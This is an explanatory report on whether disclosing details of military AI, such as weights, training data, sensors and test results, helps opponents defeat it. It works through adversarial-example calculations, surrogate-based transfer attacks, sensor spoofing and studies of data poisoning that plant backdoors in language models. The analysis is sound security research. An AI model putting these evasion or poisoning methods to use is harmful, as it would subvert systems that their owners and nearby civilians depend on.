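# Does disclosing how military AI works help opponents defeat it?

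## What is the argument against disclosing military AI systems?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, suggest targets, maintain equipment and steer drones. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury. Some diplomats and researchers want militaries to reveal more about such systems to reduce accidents and the crises they can set off. The main objection is that the same information would help an enemy defeat the systems.

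Suppose one state flies drones along a disputed border and uses a model to find vehicles in the video. The state on the other side worries that the model could mistake a line of buses for troop carriers, so its diplomats ask how the owner tested it. A frank answer would probably ease some of that worry, but it might also reveal that the model misses many vehicles parked under trees, and the rival could then hide its vehicles there.

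Such a model has weak spots because of the way it learns. Instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like from above, developers collect thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles. They run these through a neural network (a program built from layers of simple calculations) and adjust the network's numbers after each error until its output matches the marks. The trained network works on similar images but is unreliable on images unlike them, which specialists call out of distribution. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of a ship detector trained on thousands of pictures of ships that still fails when the weather changes.

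*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that gaps in a military system's training data reappear as gaps in its behaviour. A description of the training data is therefore a rough guide to where the model will fail. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing an experiment for RAND, an American research organisation, which they describe in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They filmed a Jeep from a drone over foliage and high desert and ran three vehicle detectors on the video. None had a category for Jeeps, and the developers of two had not designed them for desert. Two of the detectors still labelled the Jeep a vehicle, but the third, trained on a public data set called xView, often labelled it a building, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

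### What a military could disclose, and to whom

"Disclosure" can refer to at least seven kinds of information. The right-hand column shows what each might look like for the imaginary vehicle detector.

| Item | What it is | For the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the model: the kind, number and arrangement of its layers | An image-recognition network with 64 layers |
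| Weights | The numbers the model learns in training, also called parameters; with the architecture they determine its behaviour | A file of several million numbers |
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Drone video of one region, mostly in summer |
| Sensor dependencies | The system's reliance on particular sensors, wavelengths, resolutions or signals, and the way it combines them | Daylight video, with no infrared to check it against |
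| Test results | How often the system succeeds, and where it fails | The share of vehicles it misses under trees |
| Test procedures | How the military runs its trials and decides that a system passes | The list of conditions a trial must cover |
| Accident reports | What went wrong in use, and what the owner did about it | A bus that the system reported as a troop carrier |

A state can describe its test procedures without revealing the scores. In the example, the diplomats asked about procedures, and the answer caused trouble because it included results.

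Who receives the information matters as much as what is disclosed. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for a Canadian think tank, distinguishes internal transparency, meaning what a military's own operators and commanders can find out about a system, from external transparency. Governments have mostly committed to internal transparency. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, asks states to let their own defence personnel audit methods, data sources and documentation. The argument against disclosure hardly applies to that commitment, because states can meet it without releasing anything outside the defence ministry.

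The possible recipients of a disclosure outside the military are allies, an auditor, a rival and the public. Anything a state publishes also reaches its rivals, so disclosing to a rival differs from disclosing to the public only when it is done privately. An auditor could be a court, a legislative committee or an independent body that examines secret material behind closed doors. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes an even more limited disclosure, in which a government confirms that it carried out an internal review and states its conclusion on proportionality, but withholds the evidence. Marijan doubts that militaries will let outsiders evaluate their systems at all in the near term.

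### Kinds of attack and levels of access

An opponent can go after a model in several ways. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, sorts attacks on AI into three classes:

- In an evasion attack, the opponent alters an input on purpose so that a finished model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example. Researchers have made a 3D-printed turtle, for instance, that an image classifier labelled a rifle.
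- In data poisoning, the opponent corrupts the data a model learns from, so that it fails later.
- In model inversion, the opponent probes a model in order to reconstruct it or to learn what its training data were like. This does no damage by itself, but it can prepare the ground for an evasion attack.

Puscas adds attacks on availability, which use specially made inputs to slow a model down or stop it.

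Spoofing, which is older than all of these, means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that passes for a real one. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018) recounts how Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys in 1999 to fool NATO's infrared sensors. They needed to know which sensors NATO used, but nothing about software. An opponent may not need any trick. Marijan cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who points out that adversaries have reason to push a conflict in directions an AI system wasn't trained for. For the vehicle detector, that could mean moving at night.

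How well an attack works depends partly on how much access the attacker has to the model. Bastian's briefing distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and the weights, perhaps after stealing the code or working out which open-source parts the developers used. With black-box access, the attacker can't see inside the model but can submit inputs and observe the outputs, for example on a captured device. In the hidden-box case, the attacker can neither see inside the model nor submit inputs, but might watch how the drones patrol, guess what sort of software they run and train a stand-in, called a surrogate model. The attacker then designs the attack against the surrogate and hopes it also works on the real system. When it does, specialists say the attack transfers.

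Sources define "black-box" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker with no access to the target model, which is the Army's "hidden box". Puscas applies it to attackers with no access or extremely limited access, which covers both cases. Even Bastian's briefing is inconsistent, because a later slide describes black-box transfer attacks by an adversary with no information about the deployed model. So a statement that "black-box attacks succeed" may describe an opponent who has queried the system thousands of times or one who has never had access to it.

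A state that published its model's weights would give opponents white-box access, but calls for transparency seldom go that far. A description of the training data or a summary of test results would only improve the guesses of an opponent in the hidden-box case, leaving that opponent somewhere between the hidden box and the white box. Zhang and colleagues expect most real attackers to be in that position anyway.

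### The argument in four premises

People who raise the objection usually put it in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The disclosure tells opponents something they did not already know and could not have guessed.
2. They can turn it into an attack that works.
3. The owner cannot repair the weakness in time.
4. The harm from such attacks is greater than the harm from the accidents that disclosure would have prevented.

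Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

The first premise holds only if disclosure adds to what the opponent already knew or could guess. Breaking Defense noted that good training data are so scarce that many organisations share the same data sets, and Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, said at the time that intelligence agencies use algorithms from outside government. A military that announces it built its detector on a well-known public design may therefore tell its rivals almost nothing new, whereas disclosing its own archive of labelled drone video could tell them more. The added value to the attacker is how much the disclosure raises an attack's success above what the opponent could have achieved without it. A high success rate doesn't establish this value, because the attack might have done nearly as well without the disclosure,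 as it did in one small test by Zhang and colleagues. If the military discloses the information only to an ally or an auditor, it must also leak before it can help an opponent.

The second premise concerns whether an opponent who knows a weakness can use it. An opponent who learns that a detector fails in snow can exploit that only when there is snow. One who learns that a printed pattern confuses the detector has to print the pattern, mount it on a vehicle and get it in front of the camera at an angle and distance where it shows up. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cautions that attacks in the academic literature often ignore operational conditions and may fail in real ones. It adds that an opponent who has already broken into the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack on the AI software more practical than a mathematical attack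 on the model.

The sources disagree about the third premise, which concerns repair. Zhang and colleagues write that once a military has detected an attack, updating the model against that particular example is often trivial. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and updating the software takes hours. Detection is less certain, and they say it depends on luck and on how often people check. Puscas is more pessimistic about repair, writing that developers cannot always patch a learned model as they would ordinary software. They may have to retrain it, and a defence against one attack can leave others open or reduce the model's performance. Both views can be right if a single attack is quick to fix but the model's general vulnerability is not. With disclosure, unlike theft, the owner chooses the date and can repair a known fault before telling anyone about it.

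The fourth premise compares two harms, and someone has to estimate both. A government could accept the first three premises and still disclose if the likely attack would hide a few trucks from it and the likely accident could start a war. It could also decide against disclosing a system that its air defence depends on. The answer also depends on the kind of disclosure. The premises could easily hold for posting a model's weights on a public website but fail for giving an ally a list of test conditions.

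### Who makes the argument

Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gave the bluntest version of the argument in November 2018, when he told Breaking Defense that anyone who knows the data behind a system can find ways to "fake out" that system. His remark still summarises the worry well, but it is one expert's judgement, made without measurements, and it concerned only training data. In the article's own milder wording, an adversary who knows the data set has at least a head start.

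Even Marijan, who favours openness, grants that too much of it can be dangerous. She wants militaries to reach at least a "satisfactory level of translucency" in the uses that matter most for global security, but she accepts that revealing how systems function might show malicious actors how to poison data or interfere with operations. She gives this danger one sentence and no example, which leaves open how large the risk is.

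The US Department of Defense went further in July 2026, when it took 25 years of annual weapons-testing reports off its public website. The reports cover all kinds of weapons and come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that independently checks whether American weapons work. The department said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* This changes the first premise, because no single report has to tell an opponent anything new if the collection does. But the reasoning is too broad, since it would count against publishing almost anything about a weapon. The removal was also incomplete. On August 17, POGO, a watchdog group, found that the department had removed only the links to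 the reports, which were still at their old addresses.

The case for disclosure is that outside scrutiny gets faults repaired before they kill people, and that rivals who understand each other's systems are less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pressed the defense secretary on the first point in August 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Marijan makes an argument close to the second, that openness about military AI can help prevent escalation.

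## How does each kind of information help an opponent?

The argument's second premise is that opponents can turn a disclosure into a working attack. How they might do so depends on what the military reveals. An opponent who has a model's weights can calculate a disguise pixel by pixel, while one who knows which sensor a drone carries may need only paint, foil or a heater. The border state's vehicle detector is again a useful example because the mathematics is easiest to follow on a small system.

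### Weights

An attacker with white-box access has a working copy of the model. They can run it privately as often as they like and calculate which change to an image would do the most damage instead of guessing.

The calculation uses the gradient, which developers also use to train the model. They measure the model's error on each example with a number called the loss, which is large when the output is badly wrong. Then they calculate how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The list of those slopes is the gradient, and training adjusts the weights in many small steps against it to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for the image, with one entry per pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

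Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single line, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x' is the altered image, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each slope in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, ε. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label that one well-known photo classifier gave a picture.

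A detector far simpler than any real one can illustrate how such small changes can matter. It measures 100 features of a patch of video (such as the brightness of a spot or the sharpness of an edge), multiplies each measurement by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. The detector reports a vehicle if the total is positive, and one truck scores +2.

The attacker lowers each feature with a weight of +0.1 by ε and raises each feature with a weight of −0.1 by ε. Each change lowers the score by 0.1ε, so all 100 together lower it by 10ε. The truck goes undetected once 10ε exceeds 2, so a small change to each feature, just over 0.2, is enough.

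The effect grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. If the toy detector had 10,000 features with weights of the same size, it would miss the same truck at an ε just over 0.002. Goodfellow's team also tested a real classifier, a simple linear one that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with an ε of 0.25.

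An attacker who doesn't have the weights has to guess which are positive and which are negative. Each right guess lowers the score by 0.1ε, and each wrong one raises it by 0.1ε. If a fraction p of the guesses is right, the score falls by 10ε(2p − 1), and the attacker needs an ε above 0.2/(2p − 1) to hide the truck.

| Share of signs guessed correctly (p) | ε needed to hide the truck |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (the attacker has the weights) | just over 0.20 |
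| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (coin flips) | no reliable effect at any size |

An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights needs a larger disguise, but can usually still make one. One who guesses four out of five signs correctly needs a disguise about two-thirds bigger than an attacker who has stolen the weights. The disguise fails only if the attacker guesses the signs at random. The 100 changes then mostly cancel, producing a typical shift of about ε, compared with 10ε for the attacker who has the weights, and half the time the shift makes the truck easier to detect.

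A larger disguise is a problem if a person might notice it. Academic work usually requires the altered image to look normal to a person, which keeps ε tiny. An army hiding trucks from a drone may not care how odd they look, as long as no analyst is watching the video. An ε of 0.2 might correspond to a faint pattern in the paint and an ε of 1.0 to a garish one, and either would be acceptable if the trucks only have to get past the software. But a large enough disguise amounts to throwing a tarpaulin over the truck, which an army could think of without any information about the model.

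Real detectors are not linear, so the toy example explains them only roughly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind that claim and found it false. An image and its altered version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The method still works, but the slopes an attacker calculates at the start become less accurate as the image changes. Later attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one, an approach called projected gradient descent.

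An opponent also needs the actual weights to find some weaknesses. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit patterns in the data, which other models could also learn, from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. An attacker without access to the model has no obvious way to find these bugs, though they are presumably also the weaknesses most likely to disappear when the owner retrains it.

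A military opponent may not have the model's weights. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the Air Force, found that existing research concentrates on attacks that require unimpeded access to the model. The committee judged these attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But it made a large exception for attackers who develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the protected one.

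### Architecture

An opponent who knows the detector's architecture but not its weights can train a surrogate with the same architecture on whatever aerial images are available, then use the surrogate's gradient to calculate the disguise.

Such a disguise can transfer between two networks even though each learned its millions of numbers separately. The toy example suggests why. The surrogate amounts to a guess at the signs, and any guess clearly better than half right will hide the truck if the disguise is large enough. For real networks, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the change need only point partly the same way as the target's own gradient. They found that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than tiny scattered pockets, so a roughly right direction is enough to reach them.

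They also suggested that the directions agree because models trained for the same task learn similar functions. To test this, they altered digits to fool a deep network and showed the same digits to two simpler models. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a very different kind of model, which responds only to inputs close to examples it has stored, the figure was 54.3%. Similarity of design evidently matters, but even the very different model agreed with the deep network far more often than the 11% or so expected from random choice among the nine wrong digits.

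Five years later, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a better account of the agreement in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict what is in the picture, although people can't see them or make sense of them. Training rewards a model for using anything that helps it predict correctly, so models come to rely on these patterns. A small alteration can reverse such a pattern without visibly changing the picture.

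In their experiment, the researchers took a training image of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this across the whole training set, choosing new classes for the images, so the resulting data set looked mislabelled to a person. A new model trained on this data still did well on normal, correctly labelled images. The alterations were the only link between the images and their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats. Any two models trained on similar images will tend to learn such patterns, and a disguise that reverses a pattern for one will reverse it for the other.

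Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the fresh model had a different architecture from the one they had used to make the alterations. This is a reason not to place a high value on keeping the architecture secret. If the weak patterns come from the data, an opponent with the wrong architecture can still find many of them.

Better attack methods can also reduce the protection an owner gets from keeping a model's design secret. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used 36 image classifiers, attacking some with images prepared on others, without querying the target. The classifiers came from the two main families of image model: convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and vision transformers, which cut it into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. Attacks made with projected gradient descent, an older method, transferred poorly between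 the families. Attacks made with a newer method, which concentrates on the parts of the image that most influence the output, did transfer between them. Keeping the family secret would therefore have protected an owner fairly well against the old method but much less against the new one.

An owner might also disclose whether the model has had adversarial training, a defence that adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. In the same experiment, images prepared on surrogates with this training were more effective whether or not the target had it. Against adversarially trained targets, they reduced average accuracy to 13%, compared with 48% for images prepared on ordinary surrogates. Against ordinary targets, the figures were 27% and 33%. An attacker should use an adversarially trained surrogate in either case, so the disclosure would not change what the attacker does.

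Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict how well attacks transfer between two networks from how similar the networks are. They compared the internal activity of many convolutional networks on a scale where 1 means identical. Most pairs scored near 0.45, with a range from 0.32 to 0.57. For some kinds of attack, a statistical model could then predict the transfer rate with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied a good deal with the data used and don't establish a general law. The two most similar networks have different building blocks, but their designers made both small enough to run on phones and other devices. This suggests that an opponent who knows only that a detector must run on a drone's own processor may already have a fair idea of what kind of network to imitate.

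The analysis so far treats "architecture" as the design alone, but a transparency report could also name, under that heading, the pretrained model the developer started from. A pretrained model is one already trained on general images, which the military then adjusts with its own. Developers rarely start from nothing. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that building military detectors without public data or pretrained models is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. If the owner announces "an image-recognition network with 64 layers", an opponent learns very little. If the owner names the exact public release it started from, the opponent can download the same weights and build its surrogate from the same starting point as the target.

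### Training data

Training data help an opponent in three ways, each requiring a different amount of detail. An opponent needs the images themselves, or a collection much like them, to build a surrogate model, but only a paragraph describing the data to find blind spots. Poisoning the data requires knowing the names of its sources before the owner next trains the model.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) examines why models with similar training data share weaknesses, which bears on whether attacks transfer from a surrogate to its target. A network usually has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the concepts overlap, and changing one also changes others. Attacks exploit these overlaps. For example, the change calculated to make one of the paper's image classifiers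 label a truck as a car also weakened the evidence for "horse" and strengthened the evidence for "ship".

Which concepts overlap depends on which things tend to occur together in the data. The team showed this by training several very small artificial networks from different random starting points, then trying attacks made for one network on another. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its concepts differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When one pattern of correlation ran through all the inputs, the arrangement could hardly vary between networks, and 98% transferred.

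Those figures come from two-layer networks built for the purpose, so they are not forecasts for a drone. They do show that sharing a data set doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses, because the networks in the 5% group also had the same kind of data. Whether weaknesses are shared depends on how tightly the data constrain the result of training. Drone footage probably constrains it quite tightly, since trucks appear with roads, shadows and other trucks. In the toy detector's terms, an opponent with the owner's images could expect a higher p than one who trained on holiday photographs.

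Information about blind spots is cruder, but perhaps more useful to an opponent with no machine-learning staff. The National Academies note that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. A detector therefore gives no reliable warning of such inputs, and its operators may go on trusting it.

From the description "drone video of one region, mostly in summer", an opponent can guess that the border detector may work less well in snow or in other landscapes. The opponent has to wait for snow, but can use other gaps at any time. If the list of labelled objects leaves out motorcycles, the opponent can move soldiers on motorcycles. If the drones always filmed from directly overhead, vehicles on a steep slope will appear at an angle that was rare in the training video. The opponent can find and use these gaps without any computation or a copy of the data.

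A gap in the training data suggests where a model might fail, but models sometimes generalise across gaps, as the two detectors that recognised the RAND team's Jeep showed. An opponent who relies on a gap to hide a convoy therefore risks having it detected.

The National Academies warn that exposing the training and test data is dangerous even if nobody tampers with them, because an opponent can use them to find manipulations that make the system fail in the field after it has passed its tests. They don't say how much of that risk comes from the images themselves and how much from a description of them, a difference that matters a lot to an owner deciding what to publish.

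Poisoning changes the model instead of the scene. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger the attacker chose appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed was about the same across the language models they tested, whatever their size. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a very large model. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest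 models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish does limited harm, and in related tests the effect of a backdoor faded somewhat when training continued on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor. They poisoned the first stage of training, then put the models through the usual later stages with clean data until they could operate a computer by typing commands. The attackers knew neither the architecture nor the training recipe. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking string and 0.1% of the early text was poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, carried out the attackers' command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the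 requests that contained the trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

The two studies' results are closer than they look. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% comes to about 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text), whereas 250 of Souly's documents come to about 420,000. But Hu and colleagues also saw some successes at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or around 500,000 tokens. A small fixed amount of text can apparently plant some kind of backdoor, but a reliable and harmful one takes much more. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a routine test would not have revealed the poisoning.

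Disclosing the model's architecture would not have helped these attackers, who needed only to get their text into the training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, points out that a poisoner need not break into a protected system and may only have to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. For a language model trained on the public web, everyone already knows where that is, so a ministry that confirmed it would give away almost nothing.

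The evidence on image detectors is more reassuring so far. Liezenga and colleagues tried a known poisoning attack on 1,456 pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They put a coloured patch into some of the training images and labelled everything in those images as a military truck, hoping that the model would later report a truck whenever the patch appeared. With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it succeeded 52% of the time, but the model's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop that any competent test would catch. It was also hard to tell how much the patch contributed, because in many cases the poisoned models mislabelled clean pictures just as frequently. *BadDet+* (2026) likewise found that existing attacks on object detectors still fail in some cases when a much larger share of the data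 is poisoned.

However, the percentages in the TNO experiment may make detectors look safer than they are. The data set had only 1,456 images, so 20% of it was fewer than 300, about the same number that sufficed to poison the language models. If poisoning a detector depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share, a large archive would be no harder to poison than a small one. The data set is too small to settle this, and Liezenga and colleagues call for larger and more representative military data sets before anyone draws conclusions about the risk.

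An opponent who wants to poison a military detector also has to reach its training data. One way is through public data sets and shared pretrained models, and a disclosure that names them shows the opponent which ones to target. Another is to alter what the owner's cameras will film. The TNO team imagines an adversary who fixes patches to vehicles or buildings that the owner's drones are likely to film, and the National Academies warn that retraining on footage from operations lets in whatever the opponent has staged. Such an opponent controls only the images, though, and the attack in the TNO experiment also depended on false labels. Poisoning a source after training has finished doesn't affect the trained model, so naming the source at that point helps a poisoner only if the owner uses it again for the next version.

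### Sensor dependencies

Each disguise described so far has to get through a sensor before it can affect the model. Attacking the sensor directly is often simpler, and armed forces did this for decades before anyone trained a neural network.

An opponent who knows which wavelength a detector uses knows which signal to imitate or block. A detector that relies on daylight video can't distinguish a truck from a good painted copy, and fails in darkness or smoke. One that relies on infrared responds to heat, which is why the Serbian decoys of 1999 needed their pans of warm water. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) compares attacks on AI with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in 1944 to convince German reconnaissance that the invasion would come at Calais. It uses the story to illustrate pattern matching, but the story illustrates the importance of the sensor just as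 well, because the balloons only had to look right in aerial photographs and would not have fooled anyone on the ground.

An opponent who knows the resolution of the drone's video can work out how detailed a decoy must be. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a six-metre truck is 20 pixels long and details much smaller than 30 centimetres blur away, so a decoy truck doesn't need door handles. The same limit applies to an adversarial pattern printed on the roof, since any part of the pattern finer than a pixel is wasted. An opponent who doesn't know the resolution has to build for the sharpest camera the drone could plausibly carry, which costs more but is still affordable.

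The rule for combining sensors, known as fusion, is less obvious from outside and can matter more. Suppose the owner adds an infrared camera to the daylight one. If the system reports a vehicle only when both cameras detect it, an opponent can hide a truck by defeating just one of them, for example with a sheet that blocks heat. Planting a decoy is harder, because it must look right and be warm. If the system reports a vehicle when either camera detects it, hiding a truck means defeating both, but a painted sheet of plywood is enough to cause a false alarm. An opponent who doesn't know the rule must prepare to fool both cameras for either task, while one who knows it can sometimes fool only one.

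The Allied effort against German radar shows how an opponent can learn how a system works and use that knowledge against it. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a radar station at Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back key components of a Würzburg, the type of radar that directed German anti-aircraft guns. British specialists used these to work out exactly how the radar operated, and engineers adapted existing transmitters to broadcast noise on the frequencies that particular Würzburg sets used. The resulting jammer, called Carpet, flew on American bombers from late 1943, and by the end of the war most bombers of the US Eighth Air Force carried two. Crews used it together with Window, strips of foil cut to a length that suited the radar's wavelength. Each strip reflected the beam strongly, so a cloud of them looked like one large target on radar and hid the aircraft inside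 it.

The Allies had taken the information by force, which suggests how valuable a published specification would have been to them. More than a year passed before Carpet was in regular use on the bombers, so even an excellent disclosure takes time to turn into a countermeasure. The Germans could not replace a radar their gun batteries depended on, so they kept it and developed a series of attachments, named Laus, to help operators distinguish aircraft from the foil.

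A radar reveals its frequency each time it transmits, and anyone in range with a suitable receiver can measure it. Disclosing a radar's wavelength may therefore tell an attentive rival little that is new. A camera transmits nothing, so disclosing that a drone has no infrared camera could save that rival months of watching. Listening also cannot reveal a system's fusion rule (its method for combining sensor data), because the rule exists only in software.

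### Test results, test procedures and accident reports

Test results differ from the other kinds of information because the owner has already done the opponent's research. The opponent can read where the system fails and operate there, without training a surrogate model or designing a decoy.

How much this helps depends on how finely the owner breaks down the figures. Suppose the border detector misses 5% of vehicles in the open, 40% under trees and 60% in snow, and that 70% of the trials took place in the open, 20% under trees and 10% in snow. In the trials as a whole, it then misses 17.5%. A rival learns little from that overall figure, because it could already have guessed that the detector is decent but imperfect. With the breakdown, the rival can raise the share of misses to 40% at any time of year by keeping its vehicles under trees, or to 60% by waiting for snow.

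The advantage is bigger than those percentages suggest, because a drone usually comes back. The branches that hid the truck on the first pass will probably hide it on the fifth. If misses were random instead, a vehicle with a 40% chance of escaping detection on each pass would escape five passes in a row only about 1% of the time. Published failure conditions are valuable to an opponent because they identify errors that are likely to persist from one pass to the next.

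Results can also reveal how cautiously the owner has set the system. Any detector has a threshold, the score above which it reports a vehicle. The National Academies note that a targeting system may need few false alarms and accept more misses, while a surveillance system may need the opposite. In the toy example, the threshold was zero and the truck, at +2, needed a disguise with an ε of just over 0.2. If the owner raises the threshold to +1 to avoid striking buses, the same truck needs an ε of only just over 0.1 to go undetected. A published rate of false alarms and misses therefore helps an opponent estimate how much disguise is enough and decide whether to hide trucks or put out decoys.

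However, test results describe only one version of a model. If the owner retrains the detector on winter footage, the snow figure becomes obsolete, and a rival who still relies on it may send a convoy where the detector can now spot it. The results also won't reveal a backdoor, since Hu's poisoned models scored normally.

Test procedures expose much less, because they contain no scores, but they do show which conditions the owner doesn't test. If fog isn't on the list, an opponent might suspect that even the detector's operators don't know how it behaves in fog. As with a gap in the training data, that suspicion may be wrong, and the owner can act on the omission as easily as the opponent can.

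An accident report is narrower still because it describes a single failure, but that failure has happened in use. A report that the detector mistook a bus for a troop carrier at dusk gives an opponent one set of circumstances to recreate, perhaps to provoke a strike on civilians and embarrass the owner. If the report also explains the cause, such as few buses in the training images, it reveals a blind spot too. The accident is often public knowledge anyway, particularly when it happened on the opponent's territory.

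The table lists the attack each disclosed item makes possible and how long the owner would need to change that item. The times are rough estimates based on the work involved. Only the estimate for weights relies on a published figure, the RAND team's estimate for developing a countermeasure.

| Item | Attack it enables | Time the owner needs to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A disguise calculated for this exact model, including its individual quirks | Days to weeks to retrain, although attacks on patterns in the data may still work on the new weights |
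| Architecture | A closer surrogate, above all if the owner names the public model it started from | Weeks to months, since a new design needs fresh training and testing |
| Training data | A closer surrogate; use of missing objects, angles and seasons; poisoning of named sources before the next training | Months, or up to a year if the owner must wait for the missing season |
| Sensor dependencies | Decoys, jamming and spoofing, often with no machine learning | Weeks for a new fusion rule, months for an attachment, years for a new sensor across a fleet |
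| Test results | Operating in the conditions where the system fails | As long as it takes to repair the fault behind the figure |
| Test procedures | Trying conditions that the owner never checks | Weeks to add a condition, and longer to repair what the new trial uncovers |
| Accident reports | Recreating the circumstances of a known failure | As long as it takes to repair the cause |

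## How much does each disclosed item add to an attack?

To find the added value to the attacker, someone has to run the attack with and without the disclosed item and subtract one success rate from the other:

V(d) = S(K + d) − S(K)

Here d is the disclosed item, K is what the opponent already knew or could guess, and S is how often an attack based on that knowledge succeeds. The same item can help one opponent a lot and another not at all, because they start with a different K.

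How much a disclosed item adds also depends on how large a disguise the opponent can use. In the toy detector, an opponent with the weights needed an ε just over 0.20 to hide the truck, and one who guessed 80% of the signs correctly needed 0.33. If the opponent can use at most 0.25, the attack works with the weights but fails with the guesses. If the limit is 0.40, the weights add nothing, because the guesses are good enough to hide the truck.

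### RAND's five levels of knowledge

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues made an early direct measurement of how much each disclosed item adds to an attack. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. They trained a small convolutional network that labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker could alter every pixel and produced 10,000 altered pictures that the network had never processed. Except at the highest level, the attacker had to use a surrogate, or stand-in network, and an attacker who didn't know the architecture guessed it wrongly.

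| What the attacker had | Accuracy left | Fall in accuracy (points) | Added value over knowing nothing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 55 | – |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 | 2 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 | 3 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 | 8 |
| The weights as well | 8% | 65 | 10 |

The attacker who knew nothing caused most of the drop in accuracy. A network reduced to 18% accuracy is already close to useless, since random guessing among ten equally common categories would score 10%. The team judged either result severe enough to disrupt a military operation.

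The last 10 points look larger if we count failed attacks, because the share of pictures that the network still got right fell by more than half. If five trucks each faced those odds independently, all five would escape 37% of the time if the attacker knew nothing and 66% of the time if the attacker had the weights.

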